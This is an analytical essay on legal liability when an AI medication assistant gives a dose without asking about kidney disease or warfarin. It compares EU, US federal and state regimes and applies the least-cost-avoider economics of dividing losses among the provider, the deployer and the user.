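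Another presumption, which suits them better, applies when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then only has to show that a defect is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. The directive lists machine learning as an example of such complexity. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A court can presume the causal link under similar conditions. But much of the causation problem in these cases is not technical. Disclosure from the provider will not settle whether the customer would have mentioned her kidney disease if asked, because that depends on her. When software only prompts someone to make a harmful decision, national law determines whether the software caused the harm, and the European Law Institute warns that the answer may vary between countries.

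### Who pays in the end

If both companies are liable, the directive imposes joint and several liability, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the customer. A court may reduce the award if her fault contributed to the harm, which might happen if she concealed her kidney disease after the assistant asked about it.

However, the directive does not let a company pay less because a third party also contributed to the harm, for example by leaving out a fact. If a parent asks about a child's dose without mentioning the child's asthma, the parent appears to be a third party, since the child is not responsible for the parent. The child could then recover in full from the company, although national law might let the company seek a contribution from the parent.

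The company that pays can try to recover some of the money from the other under national law. However, the manufacturer of a larger product can make a binding agreement in advance not to seek reimbursement from a small company that supplied a defective software component. This exception would protect a start-up that supplied the chain with a module for checking drug interactions. It would not help a large model provider or a small deployer that builds on a large provider's model.

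### Which countries are ready

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and some will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summer survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

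The Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, has since passed the law. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reported that the vote was scheduled for October 8, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced the law's passage that week. The new rules will cover apps and AI systems from December 9, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

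A directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies, so someone injured in a country that has missed the deadline to implement it may have to rely on the old law until it does. Courts there must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the 1985 directive and defines products as goods or electricity, without mentioning software.

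The national laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed looser wording for the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult, which could make claims over a missing question easier to prove there. The directive generally forbids national rules stricter or more lenient than its own, so a court may have to decide whether that wording is allowed.

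Products that were on the market before December 9 stay under the old law unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. That matters for chatbots, many of which have been available for years. Unless product safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
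2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard, or increases the risk.

An update that made a health assistant ask fewer questions could easily meet the second condition, but lawyers would argue about the first. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) criticizes a similar test in EU product safety guidance because it was meant for separate software updates and is poorly suited to systems that adapt continuously. The guidance leaves unclear whether a system that changes while in use has reached the market again. For liability, however, the directive treats a substantially modified AI system as newly on the market from the moment it changes, even if the change came from its own continuous learning.

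### A wrong health tip in a newspaper

All of this assumes that a chatbot's bad answer is a software defect. The directive does not treat information as a product, and the Court of Justice applied the same principle to health advice in 2021.

On December 31, 2016, a columnist in the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The columnist told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, but should have written minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and had a severe toxic reaction. She sued the publisher, and Austria's supreme court asked the Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product.

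The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), a press release on the ruling, explains why the newspaper was not a defective product. The advice concerned horseradish, not the use or presentation of the newspaper, so it was not one of the newspaper's characteristics. The newspaper was only the medium for a service, and the directive then in force did not cover services. Advocate General Hogan, who advised the court, had also thought the claim was clearly outside the directive, according to 2TG's *VI v KRONE* (2021), a note from a London barristers' chambers. The ruling left open a claim based on the publisher's fault.

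A chatbot company could argue that its answers are advice too, and that a user who follows them is like the reader with the horseradish. The European Law Institute tentatively disagrees. It would separate information that software merely displays from information that the software generates, and it adapts the horseradish case to show the difference:

- A social media platform shows a user's old post with the wrong time in it. The platform has only displayed someone else's content, so *Krone* applies.
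- The platform's AI writes its own recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong. The software's own operation has caused the injury, so its maker can be liable.
- The AI finds several versions of the recipe but shows only the wrong one, because its training led it to favor long treatment times. The software did not write the recipe, but its selection caused the injury, so the maker can again be liable.

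A failure to ask resembles *Krone* less than any of these do. The newspaper printed a false statement, but the assistant may have given the correct usual dose of ibuprofen. The software behaved wrongly by answering before it asked about the customer's kidneys. This argument is weaker if the assistant only displayed the manufacturer's leaflet word for word.

The European Law Institute also considers whether an online chatbot is a product or a service. The answer depends on who mainly uses the software, much as a car is a product for its buyer but part of a service for a taxi passenger. To identify the main user, the Institute looks at who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who enters the prompts and who checks the output. A customer who types a question into the chain's assistant is the user by most of these measures, so the assistant is a product. If a pharmacist typed in the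 question and passed on the answer, the pharmacist would be the user and the customer would receive a service.

These distinctions are reasonable, but the European Law Institute is a private body and its view is not legally binding. The directive does not expressly distinguish between information that people write and information that software generates. Until the Court of Justice rules on the question, a company can still argue that text is information whether a person or software produced it.

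### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates companies but does not give injured people a right to damages. It matters here mainly because it requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation explaining what the models can do and where their limits are. The Act does not require providers to measure how often their models ask for missing context, though often answering too early is a limitation that a pharmacy would want to know about.

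The Act treats a company further down the supply chain as the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's obligations, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of a general system so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider then usually has to cooperate and supply the information that company needs. Reed and colleagues criticize the Act for having no separate name for a company that adapts a model for others. The pharmacy chain would normally be the provider of its assistant even if it had never trained a model.

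A breach of the Act's safety requirements could lead a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive. In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, so claimants will wait longer before they can rely on that presumption. Even then, they would have to show that the requirement breached was meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence and eased their burden of proof, including against companies that use AI but don't make it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on October 6, 2025, because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Someone who sues a hospital for carelessly relying on an AI system therefore depends on national law.

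### Proposals in the United States

The bill closest to the EU's approach is the AI LEAD Act, which Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A company that deploys another firm's system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill was still pending in the Senate in June 2026, according to the European Law Institute. By contrast, the RISE Act would protect developers from many suits when a professional uses their product.

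The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. Tsalidis, in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, defines three roles:

- A **frontier AI developer** trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. That means a model with abilities in at least two areas, such as language and planning, that could cause death or other serious harm without meaningful human control.
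- A **deployer** uses, operates, integrates or makes available such a model, for itself or for others.
- A **distributor** is anyone else who makes the model, its output or its interface available in the course of business, for instance by hosting or reselling it.

These definitions need revision. A deployer includes anyone who uses a model "for the person's own use", so a patient who asks ChatGPT a question is a deployer. On a literal reading, a parent who asks about a child's dose could be jointly liable for the child's injury. Because anyone who makes a model available is already a deployer, it is also hard to see who would count as a distributor.

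The bill treats the developer as the manufacturer and the model's harmful outputs as its product, which would largely avoid the dispute over information in *Krone*. If the model is defective, every developer, deployer and distributor whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm is jointly and severally liable. They can seek contribution from each other based on each one's share of responsibility for the harm, which depends partly on what each knew about the model's risks.

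The developer avoids liability as manufacturer only if it proves that someone else substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary instructions to the model, routine fine-tuning, and further training for a particular use do not count as substantial alterations. The pharmacy chain's instruction not to ask follow-up questions would therefore not give the provider this defense. The provider could still argue that its model was not defective, since it asks about kidney disease unless told not to. If the court agreed, the customer would have to sue the chain under the state's ordinary law.

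Under the model bill, a contract cannot require a deployer to reimburse the developer. Tsalidis argues that developers routinely use such terms to pass liability to companies that can do little to test the model. The ban does not cover a developer's promise to reimburse a deployer. It goes further than the EU directive, which mostly leaves reimbursement between companies to national law.

Courts would decide whether a model is defective by considering its testing, its safeguards, whether people could realistically control it, and whether the developer had documented known weaknesses in a form deployers could use. A tendency to give doses without asking about other medicines would be an obvious weakness to document. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

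In September 2026, several senators from both parties called for holding both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They were mainly concerned with misuse and with cyberattacks by AI agents, so their proposal has little to do with cases where a patient leaves a fact out of a question.

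### State laws and federal override

Since January 2026, defendants in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defenses, including causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A provider can therefore blame the deployer's instructions, and a deployer can blame the provider's model, but neither can blame the assistant as if it were a separate person, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

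Colorado took another approach in a 2024 law on high-risk AI, which its legislature has since revisited. As passed, the law gave developers and deployers separate duties to use reasonable care against discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and health care. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's risks and limits, while deployers had to assess its effects and notify the people concerned. Someone who received an unfavorable decision could correct wrong personal data and appeal. These steps would sometimes bring out missing context, but only after the system had decided. The law left enforcement to the state attorney general and did not create a right for individuals to sue.

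Federal law could override state rules like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to replace them. The European Law Institute mentions a draft Senate bill from March 2026 whose full title refers to "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". An executive order cannot itself repeal a state's negligence or product liability law, but an act of Congress could override it. Depending on its wording, a federal ban on state AI regulation might leave ordinary injury claims alone, or it might block them without providing a federal claim instead.

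### The regimes compared

The table calls the two companies "provider" and "deployer", whatever terms the legal text uses.

| Regime | Who is liable first | When the provider escapes | When the deployer escapes | Must the system ask for context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Deployer and provider, each for the whole loss | The model was sound, or the application's design caused the defect | The whole application, including the model, was sound | No |
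| EU AI Act | Nobody owes damages under the Act itself | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Provider | Its system was not defective | It neither substantially modified nor intentionally misused the system | No |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Provider, together with any deployer that helped cause the harm | The model was sound, or an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm | The model was sound, or the deployer's conduct was not a proximate cause | No |
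| California's autonomy law | Whoever is liable under ordinary state law | It has an ordinary defense | It has an ordinary defense | No |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | Each for its own duties, to the state | It used reasonable care | It used reasonable care | No |

The EU directive would be the easiest of these to combine with a duty to ask for missing context. It already treats a product as defective if the product lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. If a safety rule required medication assistants to ask about kidney disease before recommending a dose of ibuprofen, the customer could use a breach of that rule to show a defect, without having to persuade a court that the public expects the question.

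## Which division of liability gives the right party a reason to ask?

None of these laws and bills requires an AI system to ask for missing context, so a company's main legal reason to build one that asks is to avoid damages it might otherwise owe. If a court makes the wrong company pay, the company that could have fixed the problem may have no reason to do so.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

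Suppose another customer asks the pharmacy chain's assistant how much ibuprofen to take for a sore knee. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, but doesn't mention it. Together the two drugs can cause serious bleeding. The assistant gives the usual dose without asking what else she takes, and she has a stomach bleed that costs her $100,000.

Economists often argue that such a loss should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply. The idea owes most to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) applied it to liability without proof of fault. If the chain could add a question about blood thinners for $1,000, and training the model to ask it would cost the provider $50,000, the chain looks like the cheaper avoider. But if 200 companies have built medication assistants on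 that model, they would spend $200,000 in total to add the question, while the provider could still train the model once for $50,000. The customer could have prevented the injury by typing one more sentence, but only if she had known that warfarin mattered.

In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, Shavell (2005) points out that the idea assumes either party could have prevented the accident alone. Often several parties can each reduce the risk a little, and then each needs a reason to take care. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply Shavell's work to AI supply chains. They argue that when a rule leaves any such party with nothing to lose, that party has a reason to invest too little in prevention. For example, a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step may face liability while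 the designer of the faulty memory system behind it does not.

Customers will not necessarily provide the missing incentive. In Shavell's model, customers who can see how risky each product is will pay less for the riskier ones, so companies take care even without liability. If customers cannot observe a company's precautions, the company has no reason to pay for them unless the law makes it do so. Users cannot easily notice when an assistant fails to ask a question it needed to ask, and they may prefer the quicker answer.

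Sharing the loss may not be enough, either. Suppose failures to ask cause $1 million of injuries a year, and the provider could reduce that by $400,000 with $250,000 of extra training, so the training is worth doing. If the provider pays a fixed 40% of the losses however careful it has been, the training saves it only $160,000, so it will skip it. Under negligence, a provider that skipped the training while everyone else took care could owe the full $1 million, but it would owe nothing if it did the training. Shavell therefore finds that negligence works better than strict liability when several companies contribute to a harm independently.

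That result assumes that courts know what care was reasonable and can observe whether the company took it. Testers can check fairly easily whether a model asks about blood thinners, but a court would struggle to judge whether a provider had done enough research into better questions. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court only needs to see the harm. If the two companies could agree on who should ask and share the savings, Shavell's model predicts adequate care even under strict liability. A large pharmacy chain might negotiate such an agreement, but a small deployer on the provider's standard terms probably could not.

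The effect of dividing liability also depends on whether the precautions are substitutes or complements. A question from the model and a question on the chain's intake form are substitutes, since either would reveal the warfarin. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) finds that when injurers pay in proportion to their contributions, substitutes lead to too little care, because each injurer can rely on the other to act. Collecting a medicines list and using it are complements, because neither helps without the other. For complements, the article predicts too much care, as each company tries to reduce its share of the liability. The assistant might then ask a customer for information she has just typed into a form.

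### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | How readily the model asks, which settings deployers can change, and what the documentation says about weaknesses | Who the users are and what the deployer has already asked them |
| Deployer | Instructions to the model, intake forms, access to records, and how much of a conversation the model can see | How its instructions affect the model's questions |
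| User | The missing fact, and whether to give it truthfully | Whether the fact matters |

Providers also publish documents that set out how much freedom deployers have. OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the public framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which a model follows OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's (here, the deployer's), and then the user's. Deployers and users can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reports that the original version listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default behavior rather than a rule. A deployer that tells the model not to ask is therefore probably using a freedom that OpenAI chose to give it.

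Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also lets businesses restrict the model's default behavior, but they cannot remove certain protections. Claude should always tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. The second protection might cover a warning about bleeding, but it does not clearly cover asking about other medicines.

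Providers could make such questions compulsory, but some deployers have good reasons to turn them off. For example, a hospital pharmacist's tool may already have the patient's full medication list. A provider could let deployers turn off the question only if they supply the list another way, which would protect the warfarin patient without annoying the pharmacist.

### Four versions of the warfarin case

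Suppose the model never asks about other medicines, even when a deployer instructs it to. The provider should bear most of the loss, because only the provider can change the model's training, and one change would help every deployer. The chain could still have used an intake form or a separate question layer like the one that improved five models' diagnoses. If the provider had warned the chain about the weakness and the chain did nothing, the chain should bear a substantial share of the loss. A provider that never tested for the weakness should not escape liability by saying it had nothing to disclose, since that would reward it for not testing.

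If the model normally asks but the chain told it not to, the chain should bear most of the loss. Removing that instruction would have cost the chain almost nothing, apart from the business of customers who might leave because they dislike questions. Since the chain gains from keeping those customers, it should also pay for the resulting injuries. The provider should share the loss if it knew that the chain's assistant was recommending doses without asking questions because of that instruction, and let it continue.

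In another version, the chain dispensed the warfarin itself but never connected its prescription records to the assistant. The chain should then bear nearly all of the loss. As in *Hooks*, the pharmacy already had the information and could easily have used it, and the customer could reasonably assume that her own pharmacy knew what she took. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a comparable case, in which a chatbot fails to connect a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a school's map and nearby gun stores because the company that designed the chat interface had cut the model's memory between turns. Hilbert would shift responsibility from the model's developer to that company. In the pharmacy case, the provider might still owe a small share if its model recommended a dose without accounting for the missing list of medicines.

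Finally, suppose the assistant asked whether she took warfarin and she said no, because she feared it would refuse to help. She should normally bear the loss, because the assistant asked the right question and making the companies pay would mainly raise costs for honest users. Shavell shows that victims who expect full compensation whatever they do have no financial reason to take care. This argument is weaker for bodily injuries, since few people would risk a stomach bleed for the damages. A better reason for not holding the companies liable is that they could have done little more.

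The chain should still share the loss if it had a record of the warfarin, because it could easily have caught the lie. A customer who denies taking a "blood thinner" because she does not know that warfarin is one has not lied, and naming the drug in the question would have prevented her mistake.

### When the deployer cannot pay

Now suppose the deployer was an uninsured start-up that has since gone bankrupt. A jury assigns 30% of the fault to the provider, 50% to the start-up and 20% to the customer, whose loss is still $100,000.

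| Rule | Customer collects | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| The court divides the start-up's share between the provider and the customer | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| The start-up counts as a learned intermediary, which shields the provider | $0 | $100,000 |

Some US states use the rule in the second row. The provider has 30% of the fault and the customer has 20%, so the provider bears $30,000 of the start-up's $50,000 and the customer bears $20,000. Under the last rule, the customer could claim only against a company with no money.

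Most states have cut back joint and several liability, according to Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*. They commonly keep it only for defendants with at least a minimum share of the fault, often 50%. Under such a rule, a provider with 30% of the fault would owe $30,000. The customer could also win against the start-up but lose against the provider, and she would then get nothing under any of these rules. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, conclude that joint liability therefore usually splits the cost of an insolvency between the victim and the solvent defendant, while share-only liability leaves all of it with the victim.

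These rules also affect what the companies do before anyone is harmed. A start-up with $5,000 in assets cannot lose more than that, so a $50,000 share of liability gives it little more reason to take care than a $5,000 share would. If the law also shields the provider, neither company has much financial reason to make the assistant ask. Joint liability gives the provider a reason to check its deployers, such as by testing a medication app or requiring proof of insurance before granting access. Shavell makes the same argument for holding a contractor liable for a small subcontractor's accidents, since the contractor can insist on safety measures or refuse to hire the subcontractor.

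But joint liability can be hard on a company with a small share of the fault. Kornhauser and Revesz give an example with two defendants, one 25% at fault and the other 75%, where the claimant has an independent 50% chance of winning against each. The less culpable defendant can expect to pay nearly three quarters as much as the other, because it sometimes loses alone and has to pay everything. They also describe a "domino" effect, in which one company's insolvency leaves another with a bill so large that it too behaves as if it had nothing to lose. So neither rule always prevents more harm than the other. The domino effect is unlikely to affect a provider worth billions, but it could matter to a small company that adapts models for others.

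Evidence from ordinary accidents gives some reason for caution about joint liability. Carvell and colleagues examined US death certificates from 1981 to 2004, excluding car accidents and illegal drug overdoses. After states cut back joint liability, accidental deaths fell, mostly among young children and the elderly, and the effect grew over time. The researchers think potential defendants became more careful. An earlier study that did not treat overdoses separately found no significant effect. Both studies are limited evidence about AI providers, which can monitor and cut off their deployers more easily than most defendants can control each other.

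### Making the provider pay first

The Future of Life Institute's model bill and the AI LEAD Act both place liability on the provider first. The provider usually has the most money, and an injured user would not have to work out whose instruction had stopped the model from asking. The provider could recover part of the cost by charging medication apps more than recipe apps. If it expected $500,000 of injuries from a million health conversations, it would need an extra 50 cents per conversation. In Shavell's analysis, a higher price can be useful because people who underestimate a product's danger otherwise use it too much.

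But many people use chatbots for free, and a provider might withdraw its health features or train its models to refuse instead of raising prices. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, warn that if liability insurance becomes too expensive or unavailable, suppliers may stop offering some products. If those products reduce risk, accidents may increase. Someone who would have learned from a chatbot not to combine ibuprofen and warfarin might take both.

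How often this happens is disputed even for ordinary products. Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* criticized a study that linked limits on lawsuits to fewer deaths. It faulted the study for not checking whether products or services caused the deaths, and for relying heavily on changes in the first year after each reform, before the courts could have had much effect. Among AI providers, OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to keep answering health questions, because so many people ask them. A smaller provider with a few medical customers might well stop answering them.

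Provider-first liability also weakens the deployer's incentive unless the provider can recover money from the deployer. A chain that never pays would have little reason to connect its prescription records. The provider should therefore be able to seek reimbursement from a deployer that caused the problem, as the Future of Life Institute's bill allows.

### Making the deployer pay first

The deployer knows the setting best and can often fix the problem fastest. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would keep the regulated firm that uses an AI system, such as a bank or pharmacy, primarily responsible, while recognizing that its suppliers also affect the risk. Providers can reach much the same result through contracts that require deployers to indemnify them.

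Such a firm may be unable to manage a risk it does not know about. Reed and colleagues explain that suppliers may keep what they know confidential or may not realize they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when one company's technology interacts with another's. An instruction to keep replies short that stops a model from asking safety questions could easily be one of these risks. If only deployers paid, each would also have to find and fix the same weakness separately.

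Small deployers are the bigger problem, because many cannot pay and have little reason to insure. Shavell gives the example of someone with $10,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. Most of the premium for full insurance would go toward covering the $90,000 that this person could never pay anyway, so insurance looks like a bad deal. The law could require insurance or minimum assets, but that would keep out some small companies with useful products. And if an insurer cannot see how careful its customers are, coverage may make them less careful.

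The risk that an assistant fails to ask for missing context may be easier to insure than many other risks, because an insurer can measure it. Before setting a premium, the insurer could test the assistant on a few hundred simulated customers with hidden facts and count how often it asked about them. Lower premiums would then reward deployers whose assistants ask, before any lawsuit. This would not help a deployer whose assistant performs too badly for any insurer to cover, but such an assistant probably should not be recommending doses.

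### Dividing the loss by control

Hilbert proposes dividing liability among the layers of an AI system. The developer would be liable for the model's objectives and training, the deployer for instructions and safeguards, and the user for prompts and careless use. A court would decide what each party had chosen to do, whether that choice foreseeably caused the harm, and how much of the liability that party should bear. Hilbert would keep joint liability for harms that cannot be cleanly divided. He suggests US law on toxic waste sites as one model for harder cases, since it requires each polluter to show that its share was smaller.

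This approach suits the warfarin cases well, since each version has a different party in control. But Hilbert grades responsibility partly by how specific a party's intention was, which works better for actions than for omissions. Unlike a deployer that wrote "never ask about medicines", one that never thought about medicines had no specific intention, yet a single line of instructions might have prevented the same injury. A court should put more weight on what each company could have done and less on what it intended.

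Dividing liability this way also costs money. Shavell (2008), in a shorter survey also called *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the US liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers and other costs for every dollar victims receive. A dispute over training data, system instructions and chat memory could cost more than the harm from a typical stomach bleed. Putting the burden of proof on the companies, which hold the records, would help the customer because she would not have to reconstruct the whole system to be paid.

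### Companies that modify models

Some proposals would put separate duties on companies that alter a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls them "downstream developers". These companies may fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or build software around it. A company that fine-tunes a model to give brisk, confident answers might unintentionally stop it from asking for missing context. Under these proposals, the company might have to test the altered model and report any incidents.

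Williams and colleagues focus mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They expect rules on the original developer to be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They warn that modifiers are numerous and varied, that regulation burdens small firms more, and that a modifier may know too little about the underlying model to test it properly. But if the law relied only on the original developer, that developer might forbid useful changes to protect itself.

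Such a rule might also be too narrow for missing context. Williams and colleagues exclude companies that use an unmodified model for a specific purpose. A pharmacy that only adds an instruction not to ask questions might argue that it hasn't modified the model, although its customers would be just as exposed as if it had retrained it. Liability should therefore depend on whether the company changed how the system asks, whatever method it used.

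Open-weight models make provider-first liability harder to justify. The provider publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download, alter and run it. The provider cannot see who is using the model to recommend drug doses, suspend a careless deployer or force it to install an update. Joint liability would make the provider pay for harm caused by deployers it cannot supervise, so it might stop publishing its models. Hilbert argues that adequate warnings could move responsibility to deployers and users without stifling open development.

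However, warnings should not excuse the provider from all liability. The provider decides how the model behaves on the day of release, and before then it can test whether the model asks about other medicines. Because it cannot repair the model later, it has more reason to test carefully than a provider that can. It should be liable for weaknesses already in the weights when it released them, and a company that alters the weights should be liable for its changes. An injured user may then have a claim only against a small company that altered the model and cannot pay, which strengthens the case for requiring insurance from anyone who offers such a model for medical advice.

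Open weights make fault easier to prove. The warfarin customer's expert could download the original model, give it her question and compare its reply with the one she received. If the original asks about blood thinners and the deployer's version did not, the expert has good evidence that the deployer's changes caused the failure. With a closed model, the customer would probably need a court order to run the same test.
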